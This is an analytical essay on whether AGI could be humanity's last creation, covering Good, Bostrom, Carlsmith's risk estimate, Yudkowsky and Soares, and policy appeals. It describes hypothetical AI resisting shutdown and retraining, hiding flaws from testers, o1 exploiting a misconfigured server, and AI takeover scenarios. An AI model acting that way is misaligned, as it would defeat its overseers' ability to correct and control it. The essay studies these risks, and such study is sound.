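# Whether artificial general intelligence could be humanity's last creation, and whether that question should lead the philosophy of AGI

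## What it would mean for AGI to be humanity's last creation

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. Some philosophers and AI researchers believe that such a system could be the last thing humanity creates, and many of them think that preventing this should be the first concern of anyone who thinks about AGI. The best-known wording of the idea comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that the first machine far more intelligent than any human would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

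Good's claim holds only if the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. This reasoning does not show that the machine would do what people want, which is why Good needed the condition. That condition is demanding because the machine, rather than people, would have to work out how to control it, and people would have to trust its answer. But a machine that answers honestly is already largely under control, and the passage does not explain how anyone would get such a machine.

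The word "need" matters too, because people with a docile machine could go on inventing for pleasure. A University of Cambridge article, reposted in Afflictor's *This Machine Would Be The 'Last Invention' That Mankind Will Ever Make*, changes "need ever make" to "will ever make", which turns a remark about necessity into a prediction that human invention will stop. Good himself carelessly repeated the claim without its condition in his paper's conclusions, and added that the machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century.

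### AGI and superintelligence

Good's machine is closer to superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain, than to what people now mean by AGI. Good thought the gap between the two was small. In his view, a machine with only ordinary human abilities would be a poor investment, but for double the cost it could probably be ultraintelligent. Anyone who applies his sentence to AGI must therefore also assume either that AGI would lead to superintelligence or that machines of roughly human ability would be enough to bring about the outcome in question.

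Writers also disagree about how much a system must do to count as AGI. According to Scienceline's *From AI to AGI* (2026), some experts would use the name for AI as capable as humans across many domains, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has warned that AI may outperform people at a wide array of important tasks in as little as a year or two. Carl Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at Oxford, gives a stricter definition in a Project Syndicate essay reprinted by the Taipei Times (2026), where he writes that AGI is generally understood as a model that can perform any cognitive task. A system could match humans across many domains years before it could perform any cognitive task, so two people who give different dates for AGI may still expect the same progress. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *What Will Remain for People to Do* notes that economists also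 use several terms, including "transformative AI", AGI and superintelligence, when they model systems much more capable than today's.

Some critics also suspect that the vagueness of the term "AGI" suits the industry. In *The AGI Mythology*, the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, describes the promise of AGI as central to those companies' pitch to investors. That is a reason to distrust a company's announcement that AGI is near or has arrived, but it has little bearing on what AGI would do if it were built.

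### Three meanings of "last"

Calling AGI humanity's last creation can mean that people would no longer need to invent anything, that they could no longer decide what happens to them, or that they would no longer exist. Good's sentence, taken literally, has only the first meaning.

Frey disputes that literal claim but does not address the other two. His essay in the Taipei Times grants, for the sake of argument, that future systems will produce solutions far beyond those of today's models. He then argues that discovery takes a series of steps, and the weakest step limits the whole process. AGI might greatly speed up early medical research, but a drug would still have to go through clinical trials, manufacture and regulatory approval. Much of the knowledge needed for production was also never written down, which is why delegations from Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union travelled to see Henry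 Ford's factories. And to make people unnecessary, AGI would have to outperform people who are themselves using AGI. Frey gives the example of Go, where the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. In 2023, researchers showed that an amateur with modest computing skills could reliably beat the best programs by steering them into unusual positions.

Good expected close cooperation between people and machines to produce the best intellectual work only until an ultraintelligent machine existed. Frey treats the partnership as lasting. His examples make a good case that the need for people would fade slowly and unevenly, but a weaker case that it would never fade, since machines might eventually learn to run trials and factories too. Even if he is right, people could still be needed but lose their influence over decisions, just as a factory may depend on workers who have no say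 in what it makes.

### The idea before 2014

The worry about control is older than Good's sentence. Muehlhauser (2012) quotes Turing, who died in 1954, as writing that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Good himself discussed the subject in a December 1958 lecture at IBM, which the company printed as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). He said that once engineers had a machine good enough to design a better one, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, an "explosion" would follow and people would no longer have to work. Whether this led to Utopia or to "the extermination of the human race" would depend on how the machines handled the problem. Good said the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings.

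Norbert Wiener (1960), the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued that people could also lose control of machines because of their speed. Machines act faster than people can follow, so people may understand what a machine is doing only long after it has finished, when their criticism is useless. He compared this to a driver whose car hits the wall before he can react to what he sees. This argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, because a machine could escape its makers' control just by being faster than they are.

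The fear was familiar enough to appear in the business press before Good's paper came out. *Will the Computer Outwit Man* (Burck 1964), an article in *Fortune*, opened with Frankenstein's monster and the sorcerer's apprentice. Good's paper opens with the hopeful line "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine," but he was less sure than that suggests. He cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much. But he added that "the sign is uncertain" and that the human race might become redundant.

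Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, took up the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the essay in which he made superhuman intelligence the essence of what he called the Singularity. Vinge quoted Good's condition in full. James Barrat, a documentary film-maker, complains that most writers do not. Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book *Our Final Invention* (2013), also describes a biographical note that Good wrote in 1998, when a computer society gave him an award. Writing in the third person, Good said he now suspected that "survival" in his opening line should read "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over. The note is mostly about the rest of his life, and its few sentences on the machine give no argument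 beyond the remark about competition. They do make it hard to keep counting Good among the optimists, as Barrat had done.

Barrat wrote as a journalist. Brundage (2015) reviewed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and judged it markedly more rigorous than the earlier literature, including Barrat's book. Bostrom had by then spent more than a decade on the concept that most of the later debate uses.

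### Existential risk

Bostrom set out the concept of existential risk in *Existential Risks* (2002). It was never only about death: an outcome counted as "terminal" for its victims if it left them "irreversibly crippled". In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he defined an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life too early, or to bring about the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". He divided such catastrophes into four classes:

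- human extinction before "technological maturity", the stage at which a civilisation has close to the greatest productivity and control over nature that is feasible;
- permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches that stage;
- flawed realization, in which humanity reaches it in a way that is bad beyond repair;
- subsequent ruination, in which humanity reaches it with good prospects and then loses them for ever.

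Toby Ord, also a philosopher at Oxford, defines existential catastrophe more briefly in *The Precipice* (2020), as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

On both definitions, a world in which machines do all the inventing and people live well is not a catastrophe. It might even be the quickest way to technological maturity. It would become a catastrophe only if it went permanently and badly wrong, which might happen if people could never again change how they lived.

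Loss of human control is harder to classify. It counts as an existential catastrophe if it is permanent and destroys most of the future's value. Bostrom mentions a stable global regime that blocks further technological change as one way humanity could stagnate, and a machine could run such a regime. But if a machine took over the major decisions from humans and then looked after people and their descendants extremely well, that would not clearly be a catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. Under Ord's, the answer depends on whether humanity still has its potential if it cannot steer its own future, and people who prize self-government will say it does not.

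The death of every human being would usually be an existential catastrophe, but it need not be one. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, and he says that our descendants could cease to belong to *Homo sapiens* without any catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) argues that AI replacing humans as the dominant kind of being on Earth need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided that the AI was intelligent and sentient. The same might be true of AI without feelings if it went on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives. Killing everyone alive would still be a monstrous crime, but an existential catastrophe is defined by the loss to the whole future, and such a crime could in principle leave much of that future's value intact.

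Greaves also shows that the definition is hard to state exactly. A definition that covers only extinction is too narrow, because it omits a nuclear war after which the survivors never rise above subsistence. She considers defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Under that definition, people who had just seen a totalitarian government use AI to seize the world could not be certain that this was an existential catastrophe, since the government might later fall. One remedy is to count the loss of *expected* value, the average over possible futures weighted by their probability, so that a takeover that will very likely last counts immediately.

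Critics from outside this tradition object to what the concept leaves out. In 2002 Bostrom gave genocide as an example of a local terminal risk, one that destroys a group without threatening the whole of humankind. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, argues that genocide fits Bostrom's own words about a permanent constraint on humanity's potential, because those who commit it seek to remove some ways of being human from the earth forever. The objection is much stronger if that potential includes the variety of human ways of life than if it is a single total, which other people could make up later.

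### The threat claim and the priority claim

Discussions of AGI often combine two claims. The threat claim is that AGI could, with a probability worth acting on, cause an existential catastrophe. The priority claim is that existential risk should be the central concern of the philosophy and ethics of AGI. The threat claim is mainly about what may happen, but deciding which probabilities are "worth acting on" involves a value judgement. For Bostrom, even a small probability can matter a great deal when the loss would be so large. A forecast alone cannot establish the priority claim, because that claim is about what deserves attention first.

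A person can accept the threat claim and reject the priority claim. Suppose a philosopher thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that AGI will kill everyone, and holds a "person-affecting" view of ethics, on which an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody. Greaves observes that it is unclear how bad extinction is on such views. Bostrom's case rests heavily on the future people who would never live, at least 10^16 on his most cautious estimate, but this philosopher need not count their absence as a loss. She would still count the deaths of everyone now alive as a loss and want someone to prevent them, but she could weigh that danger against the other wrongs AI does to living people without giving it the central place.

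A person can also accept the priority claim without the threat claim. Suppose she takes the opening line of Good's 1965 paper at face value, fears nuclear war above all, and is confident that intelligent machines will be docile. She would see existential risk as the central question in the ethics of AGI because she expects AGI to remove that risk, and she would think the great moral error was to build it too late. Good came close to this position in 1965, but he was not confident that the machine would be docile.

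## The argument that AGI could end human life or human control

The threat claim rests on a chain of reasoning that several people put together over about fifty years. Good supplied one link in 1965, and most of the others date from between 2008 and 2019. People who find the reasoning convincing would accept something close to these six premises:

1. People can build AGI.
2. AGI would lead to systems far more able than any human, perhaps through an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems design better AI systems at an increasing pace.
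3. High ability does not bring good goals with it.
4. Most goals would give a very able system reasons to gather resources and resist correction.
5. Present methods do not reliably give a system the goals its makers intend.
6. A sufficiently able system with the wrong goals could prevail over humanity.

If all six are true, AGI could cause an existential catastrophe. How likely that is depends partly on whether people might decide not to build such systems or might find better methods in time. A well-known attempt to estimate the probability is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are much more pessimistic in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), where they argue that catastrophe will happen by default.

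### Where the premises come from

Good assumed that people could build a machine as able as themselves. The philosopher David Chalmers argued for it in a 2010 paper on the singularity. His simplest argument is that the human brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it on a computer, and that the emulation would be as intelligent as the original. He added that evolution, a mindless process, produced human intelligence, so engineers should be able to produce it too. Chalmers claimed only that this would happen within centuries. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and where Soares is president, expects it much sooner. *The Problem*, which MIRI published in 2025, says that MIRI's researchers would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away.

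The argument that AGI would lead to much greater ability began with Good's observation that designing machines is itself intellectual work. In Chalmers's more careful version, if people build AI by a method they can keep improving, a better method will produce a more intelligent system, which can then improve the method again. The brain's physical limits are another reason to expect machines to pass the human level. A brain has to fit inside a skull and runs on about 20 watts, and Carlsmith notes that its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while computer chips run at about two billion cycles a second. MIRI points to AlphaGo Zero, which started with no knowledge of Go and surpassed every human player in three days, though the amateurs' later wins against top Go programs show that such a system can still have serious weaknesses.

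It is less certain how fast this would happen. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of progress into years or months. Carlsmith deliberately puts less weight on an intelligence explosion than earlier writers did. He thinks rapid progress would increase the danger by leaving people less time to learn from mistakes, but that machines could take control even if their abilities improved gradually.

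The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom named the thesis in a 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*, and defended it again in his book *Superintelligence*. Carlsmith, who refers readers to a discussion by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, gives the example of a system built to lose at chess. Making the system more intelligent will make it better at losing, but won't make it see that it ought to win or to reduce poverty, even after it has learned exactly what people mean by "ought".

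The thesis implies that a mind able to outthink people would not necessarily be wise enough to treat them well. Intelligence and certain goals might still tend to go together in practice, a point that Carlsmith first heard from Chalmers. The thesis therefore shows only that a highly intelligent machine could have terrible goals. Anyone who thinks it probably would have them needs a further reason, and for most people in this debate that reason is the way developers now train AI.

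The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems of many designs would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their makers took steps to prevent it. This matters because a bad goal might be harmless if the machine pursued it modestly. Bostrom developed Omohundro's argument into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals would seek similar means, such as resources and self-preservation. Russell's example is a robot whose job is to fetch coffee. The robot has no fear of death, but it can't fetch the coffee if it's switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. It would have the same reason if its job were to cure cancer or count blades of grass. It would also have a reason to resist retraining, because it would serve its current goal badly if people gave it a different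 one.

Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini call this part of the case the "Problem of Power-Seeking" in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk. Carlsmith explains why power-seeking matters more than other faults, using the example of an AI system that runs an electrical grid. A flaw in the system's goals makes it send power only to town A during certain storms. Town B suffers, but engineers can notice the fault and correct it. They would have a much harder time with a system that broke into other computers to improve its calculations or tried to keep the engineers out of the control room.

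Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim about how real systems will turn out. One piece of evidence in his report is an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated room. OpenAI rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them. It gave neither team any reward for touching the blocks and ramps in the room. The hiders still learned to barricade themselves in with blocks. When the seekers learned to climb over with a ramp, the hiders began taking the ramp first and locking it inside. This is a clear case of agents learning to control resources because doing so helps with something else. But it is weak evidence about what a machine would do against its makers' wishes because, as Carlsmith says, the trainers were not trying to discourage the behaviour, and it is unclear how much the agents planned.

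Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* has as a main theme the difficulty of giving machines the right goals. People can't write down everything they care about, and a machine that pursues an incomplete list may sacrifice whatever the list leaves out. Modern AI adds a further difficulty because developers don't write the goals at all. They adjust billions of numbers inside a system until its outputs score well. MIRI therefore separates outer alignment, choosing a goal that would be safe in a very able system, from inner alignment, getting any chosen goal into the system. It considers inner alignment the more basic problem and believes nobody is close to solving it.

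AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes how Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to evolution. Natural selection led people to seek energy-rich food by giving them a liking for sweetness. Once people had enough control over their surroundings, they invented sucralose, which satisfies that liking but provides no energy. Similarly, an AI trained to win human approval might acquire some inner preference that produces approval during training. If it later gained more power, it might satisfy that preference in a way no one wanted, for instance by drugging people to make them express happiness.

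Finally, the argument requires that the machine be able to defeat humans. Russell calls this worry the gorilla problem. Humans are more intelligent than gorillas, so the survival of gorillas now depends on what humans decide. Carlsmith finds such comparisons suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did not steer human evolution, whereas people will have a good deal of control over how they build AI.

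MIRI offers a more direct argument. It asks readers to imagine, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than ordinary people, fitting about two hundred years of thinking into every week. MIRI argues that such a nation would defeat everyone else for the same reason a modern army would defeat an eleventh-century one. It admits that waiting for experiments would slow the nation down, which is close to Frey's point about drug trials. But it replies that fast thinkers find ways to need fewer experiments, as designers of space probes already do by planning carefully and running simulations first. That is plausible for some technologies, but it leaves open how much slower the machine's progress would be than its thinking.

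### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith's report is about what he calls APS systems, for "advanced", "planning" and "strategically aware". These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans using a model of the world, and that model is good enough to represent what they would gain from having power over people. AlphaGo makes plans, but it is not an APS system because its model covers only the board. A system could meet the definition without being able to do everything that people can, so Carlsmith's threshold is lower than AGI.

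He set 2070 as the deadline to remind himself that he and many of his readers, or their children, should live to see whether he was right. Each probability in his argument assumes that all the earlier premises are true, so multiplying the six probabilities gives the probability that every premise is true. The table below adds two final columns to his figures, showing the running product and what the total would be if that row's premise were certain and his other figures stayed the same.

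| By 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Running product | Total if this premise were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 12.8% |
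| Some deployed systems do seek power in such ways, with effects on the scale of $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% | 7.9% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

He bases the 65 per cent for feasibility mostly on forecasts by his colleagues and other experts. He gives 80 per cent to incentives because planning and strategic awareness seem useful for many of the things people want AI to do. The remaining 20 per cent is for the possibility that collections of specialised systems do nearly all of that work.

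Carlsmith's 40 per cent estimate for the difficulty of alignment depends on a distinction between full and practical safety. It seems very hard to build a useful system that would never seek power in any physically possible situation. But people only need it to behave well in the situations it actually meets, many of which they can control. He also doubts that dangerous systems would often look attractive to deploy, because ordinary testing should expose many of their problems unless the systems hide them. To do so on purpose, a system would have to understand its own position. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023), which matches its claims to Carlsmith's premises, therefore lists as a precondition that some systems will know they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use.

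If building safe systems turns out to be that much harder, Carlsmith thinks trillion-dollar damage is more likely than not, because developers differ in how careful they are and the careful ones would fear being left behind. He gives only a 40 per cent chance that the damage would then grow into a loss of power for nearly everyone. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far short of the defeat of humanity, and by then people would have strong reasons to respond. He compares this to how nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power. He admits he had not thought very much about the final figure of 95 per cent.

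The six probabilities multiply to about 5 per cent. Halving any one of them halves the total, to about 2.6 per cent. Only the two 40 per cent probabilities can be doubled, because the others would go above 100 per cent. Doubling one raises the total to about 10 per cent, and doubling both raises it to about 21 per cent. Someone who thinks Carlsmith is too optimistic therefore has to dispute mainly his estimates of how hard alignment is and whether a serious failure would spread to the whole world. Even certainty that people will be able to build these systems by 2070 would raise the total only to 8 per cent.

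Carlsmith did not claim that his figures were precise. When he tried low and high values for all the premises, the total ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood and the considerations he had in mind. He also warned that most of the people he discussed these questions with were friends and colleagues who already worried about them. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10 per cent, but the note does not give new figures for the separate premises.

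### What multiplying can hide

Carlsmith's method is valid only if each probability takes the earlier premises into account, which is hard to do. In an invented example, the world is equally likely to be competent or careless. In a competent world, the chance that alignment proves very hard is 10 per cent, and so is the chance that a serious failure spreads to all of humanity. In a careless world, each chance is 70 per cent. Each premise taken alone then has a probability of 40 per cent, and multiplying the two gives 16 per cent. But the true probability that both hold is 25 per cent, because if alignment proves very hard, the world is more likely to be a careless one. The chance that the failure spreads, given that alignment proves very hard, is therefore 62.5 per cent. Using that figure instead of 40 per cent in Carlsmith's calculation would raise his total from 5 to 8 per cent.

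The number of steps in the argument also affects the final estimate. Soares points out in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) that people like to look reasonably uncertain, so they give each step a probability near 50 per cent. Multiplying six such probabilities gives about 1.5 per cent, and multiplying three gives 12.5 per cent, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's estimate of 5 per cent lies between these figures, and Soares suspects that it came mostly from the format.

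Carlsmith anticipated part of this complaint. His appendix gives a shorter version with three premises, which are that people can build APS systems (65 per cent), that safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive (35 per cent), and that the dangerous ones disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale (20 per cent). The result is again about 5 per cent. This is only partly reassuring, because he was already used to the longer version and tried to keep his answers consistent. He also observes that shortening an argument can mislead in the opposite direction, by hiding how many separate things have to happen. In reply to Soares, he gave the example of a person who wins the lottery and is then struck by lightning while a shark is eating him, a story that would look more likely than it is if it were not broken into steps.

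Soares thought a fair test would also break survival into several required steps. In his example, which he said did not use his own numbers, humanity survives until 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously and competently. Probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent would then give humanity only a 22.5 per cent chance of surviving. Carlsmith answered that survival doesn't strictly require all three, because a mediocre group of researchers might still solve an easy problem. He is right, so the example doesn't show that survival is unlikely, but it does show how much an estimate depends on which outcome a writer breaks into required steps.

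Multiplying also leaves out other ways to reach the same outcome. Someone might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for cases like these. His total does not cover catastrophes without power-seeking machines, such as AI giving too much power to the wrong people. It also excludes slower ways people might lose control.

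### Why Yudkowsky and Soares think catastrophe is the default

The six-step format alone cannot explain the low number, because Soares used the same six steps and got a high one. In his comments on the report, he gave 85 per cent to feasibility by 2070, 100 per cent to strong incentives, 90 per cent to the difficulty of alignment, 95 per cent each to serious damage and to the loss of human power, and 100 per cent to that loss being a catastrophe. The product is about 69 per cent. These were quick guesses, and he thought the true figure was higher. He was also considering a somewhat broader class of dangerous systems than Carlsmith was.

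Soares put five of the six premises at 90 per cent or more. The exception was the date, so most of the hope in his figures came from the chance that humanity has more time than he expected. But the date is a minor part of his disagreement with Carlsmith. If Carlsmith adopted Soares's figure for feasibility by that date and kept his own figures for the other premises, his total would rise from 5 to about 7 per cent. If he instead adopted Soares's figures for the difficulty of alignment and the loss of human power, it would rise to 27 per cent.

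MIRI's researchers argue that solving problems over a long period is almost the same thing as pursuing a goal, because the solver has to keep returning to the task whenever something gets in the way. The chess program Stockfish, for example, constantly changes its tactics but always plays to win. This is why the researchers are so certain that companies, which want AI that can finish long and difficult projects, will build systems that pursue goals persistently. Such systems would not need feelings or desires. If the argument is right, Carlsmith's alternative, an economy run almost entirely by specialised tools without broader goals, is unlikely to last.

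For Soares's argument to hold, alignment only had to be too difficult to solve in the time between the first sufficiently capable system and the first reckless use of one. He did not claim that it was uniquely difficult. He compared hoping that it would be easy to a programmer hoping that new code will have no bugs. He expected that developers who caught a system planning to kill everyone would retrain it until the plans stopped showing up in their tests, which might leave the planning itself in place. Carlsmith found it hard to believe that developers would respond this way to such a blatant case. He also gave less weight to the comparison with evolution, because AI developers can try to prevent their systems from developing goals of their own, which natural selection did not do.

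The book takes the same view of alignment. According to AI Frontiers, Yudkowsky and Soares say that only a very narrow range of inner drives would keep a powerful system on the side of human well-being in all circumstances, and that training is very unlikely to produce drives in that range. They think such a system could destroy people without malice, just as people who wish orangutans no harm destroy their forests for the land. For the same reason, they expect the machines to fill the future with things that have no value for anyone, so they are sure that a loss of human power would be a catastrophe. As evidence, they cite incidents involving recent models, such as one in which OpenAI's o1 completed a hacking task by starting a server that its testers had mistakenly left off.

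Their confidence that the machines would win rests on a distinction between "hard calls" and "easy calls". No one can predict which moves the chess engine Stockfish will make against a grandmaster, but anyone can predict that it will win. They think people can likewise know that a superintelligence would defeat humanity without knowing how. In a fictional scenario in the book, an AI no cleverer than a moderately gifted human genius wins because it can copy itself at once and work without rest. The chess comparison is a good reply to anyone who demands a detailed account of the defeat before taking the danger seriously, but it is less help in deciding whether the world is enough like chess, where both players start with equal forces and can see everything that matters.

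MIRI puts the probability of human extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments do not act aggressively and soon. This figure is not directly comparable with Carlsmith's 5 per cent, because MIRI assumes governments fail to step in and counts only extinction, while Carlsmith allows for any human response and counts every permanent loss of power that ruins the future. Assuming that APS systems are possible by 2070, Carlsmith's original numbers give about 8 per cent and Soares's give about 81, so most of the gap between their estimates remains.

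Carlsmith and Soares disagree most about how much people will be able to learn from failure. Carlsmith expects years of work with systems advanced enough to reveal the real problem but too weak to take over, and he thinks a disaster that killed 50 million people would lead to research bans and even threats of war against countries that broke them. Soares doubts that such a disaster will happen, because few systems would be able to do trillion-dollar damage but not kill everyone, and he thinks progress might carry AI past that stage in a weekend. He also thinks governments would waste the warning, as he believed they were wasting the one from COVID-19, which had not led them to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling and said he was thinking of raising his estimate of the chance that serious damage would grow into a complete loss of human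 power.

A Lawfare review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system. The three are closely connected. Adler notes in his review of the book that Yudkowsky and Soares do not think alignment is impossible, but fear that people may get only one attempt at it with superintelligence. If weaker systems fail first, in ways that teach their makers what will go wrong with stronger ones, then the first superintelligence will not really be a first attempt, and the case for near-certain catastrophe becomes much weaker.

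## The argument that existential risk should come first

Suppose Carlsmith's original estimate is right, and there is a 5 per cent chance that AI will permanently take power away from humanity by 2070. Nearly everyone would agree that people should try to prevent that. But it does not follow that preventing it should come before everything else that matters about AGI, since many other harms are far more likely and some are already happening. Anyone who argues from the threat claim to the priority claim needs to explain why this danger deserves more attention than its probability alone justifies.

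### Why extinction might outweigh other disasters

Many philosophers who put existential risk first point to the people who would never live. In 1984 Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity with a war that kills everyone. He thought the second would be far worse, although it kills only 1 per cent more of humanity, because it also prevents every later generation from existing. Bostrom's most cautious estimate is that 10^16 future lives are at stake. On that estimate, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a billion would save ten million lives on average, ten times as many as a programme certain to save a million. Thorstad, who argues against this reasoning in *High risk, low reward*, calls its conclusion the "astronomical value thesis".

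The thesis is closely tied to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time, but a person can hold one without the other. Shulman and Thornley point out in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that some longtermists care more about preventing future suffering than about ensuring that future people exist. In *The Precipice*, Ord shares Bostrom's concern for the future but also appeals to the past, arguing that a generation that let humanity die out would throw away everything earlier generations had built and handed down. A person can accept this argument without placing any value on people who might never exist.

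People also tend to make dangerous technology safer by learning from their mistakes. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) gives the example of the 1954 Castle Bravo test, in which American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb to release 6 megatons and it released 15. The fallout caused many deaths and exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation, but the designers survived and could find out what had gone wrong. Nobody could correct an error that killed everyone, so people would have to take precautions before they had the evidence that normally justifies them. How much this strengthens the argument depends on whether weaker AI systems would fail visibly first, which Carlsmith and Soares dispute.

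Neglect is a more practical reason to put existential risk first. Thorstad notes that even the largest countries bear only a fraction of a global risk, so each would rather leave prevention to the others, and that short election cycles discourage politicians from working for the distant future. Where few people work on a problem, the easiest work is still undone, so an extra researcher achieves more. Shulman and Thornley describe $20 million in grants for AI safety research from the US National Science Foundation as a promising step, while their own plan allows up to $10 billion over a decade for AI safety and governance. But this reason holds only while the problem is neglected, so it cannot make existential risk the permanent centre of the ethics of AGI.

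### What public appeals have asked for

The best-known public appeal about extinction risk from AI is weaker than the claim that existential risk should come first. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. They said that reducing this risk should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They did not rank extinction above AI's other harms or propose any measures.

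In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, published an appeal that went much further. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until people could make it reliably safe and controllable. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*, reports that they included scientists, celebrities, policymakers and faith leaders. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatures.

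Employees of the leading AI companies made a milder request on 28 July 2026. Their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asked Washington to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of AI research. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatories, among them Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of the company Safe Superintelligence. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the letter as a request for the means to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, read it the same way and said he would go somewhat further. The letter did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international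 coordination to pace automated research* made clear.

The signatories turned to a government because no company or country can slow the field alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing ahead, whatever the other does, although both would gain if both held back. Altman had said that developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to adapt. In a September 2026 letter on the New York State Assembly's website, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" at once and to work together until progress on safety had overtaken progress on capabilities.

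The four texts show that many well-informed people take the threat claim seriously, but they are poor evidence for the priority claim, which few signatories needed to consider. A person could sign all four and still think that surveillance or discrimination is the central question in the ethics of AI.

### The case from people now alive

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should do far more to prevent catastrophes even if future generations do not matter. They use the same cost-benefit analysis that American agencies apply to road barriers and pollution rules. The agencies estimate how much people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $700 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, the group would pay $7 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life.

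Shulman and Thornley apply this to a package of measures against engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They expect it to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years, and to reduce the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then runs as follows:

- A global catastrophe, on their definition, kills at least 5 billion people. The world has fewer than 9 billion, so an American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in one.
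- Reducing the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points therefore reduces each American's chance of death by about 0.055 points.
- Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
- At $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the whole benefit arrives only after ten years, and the government discounts it at 7 per cent a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

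The benefit exceeds the cost, and about $517 billion of the benefit would go to Americans already alive. Under less cautious assumptions (a reduction of 0.5 points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 per cent), the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

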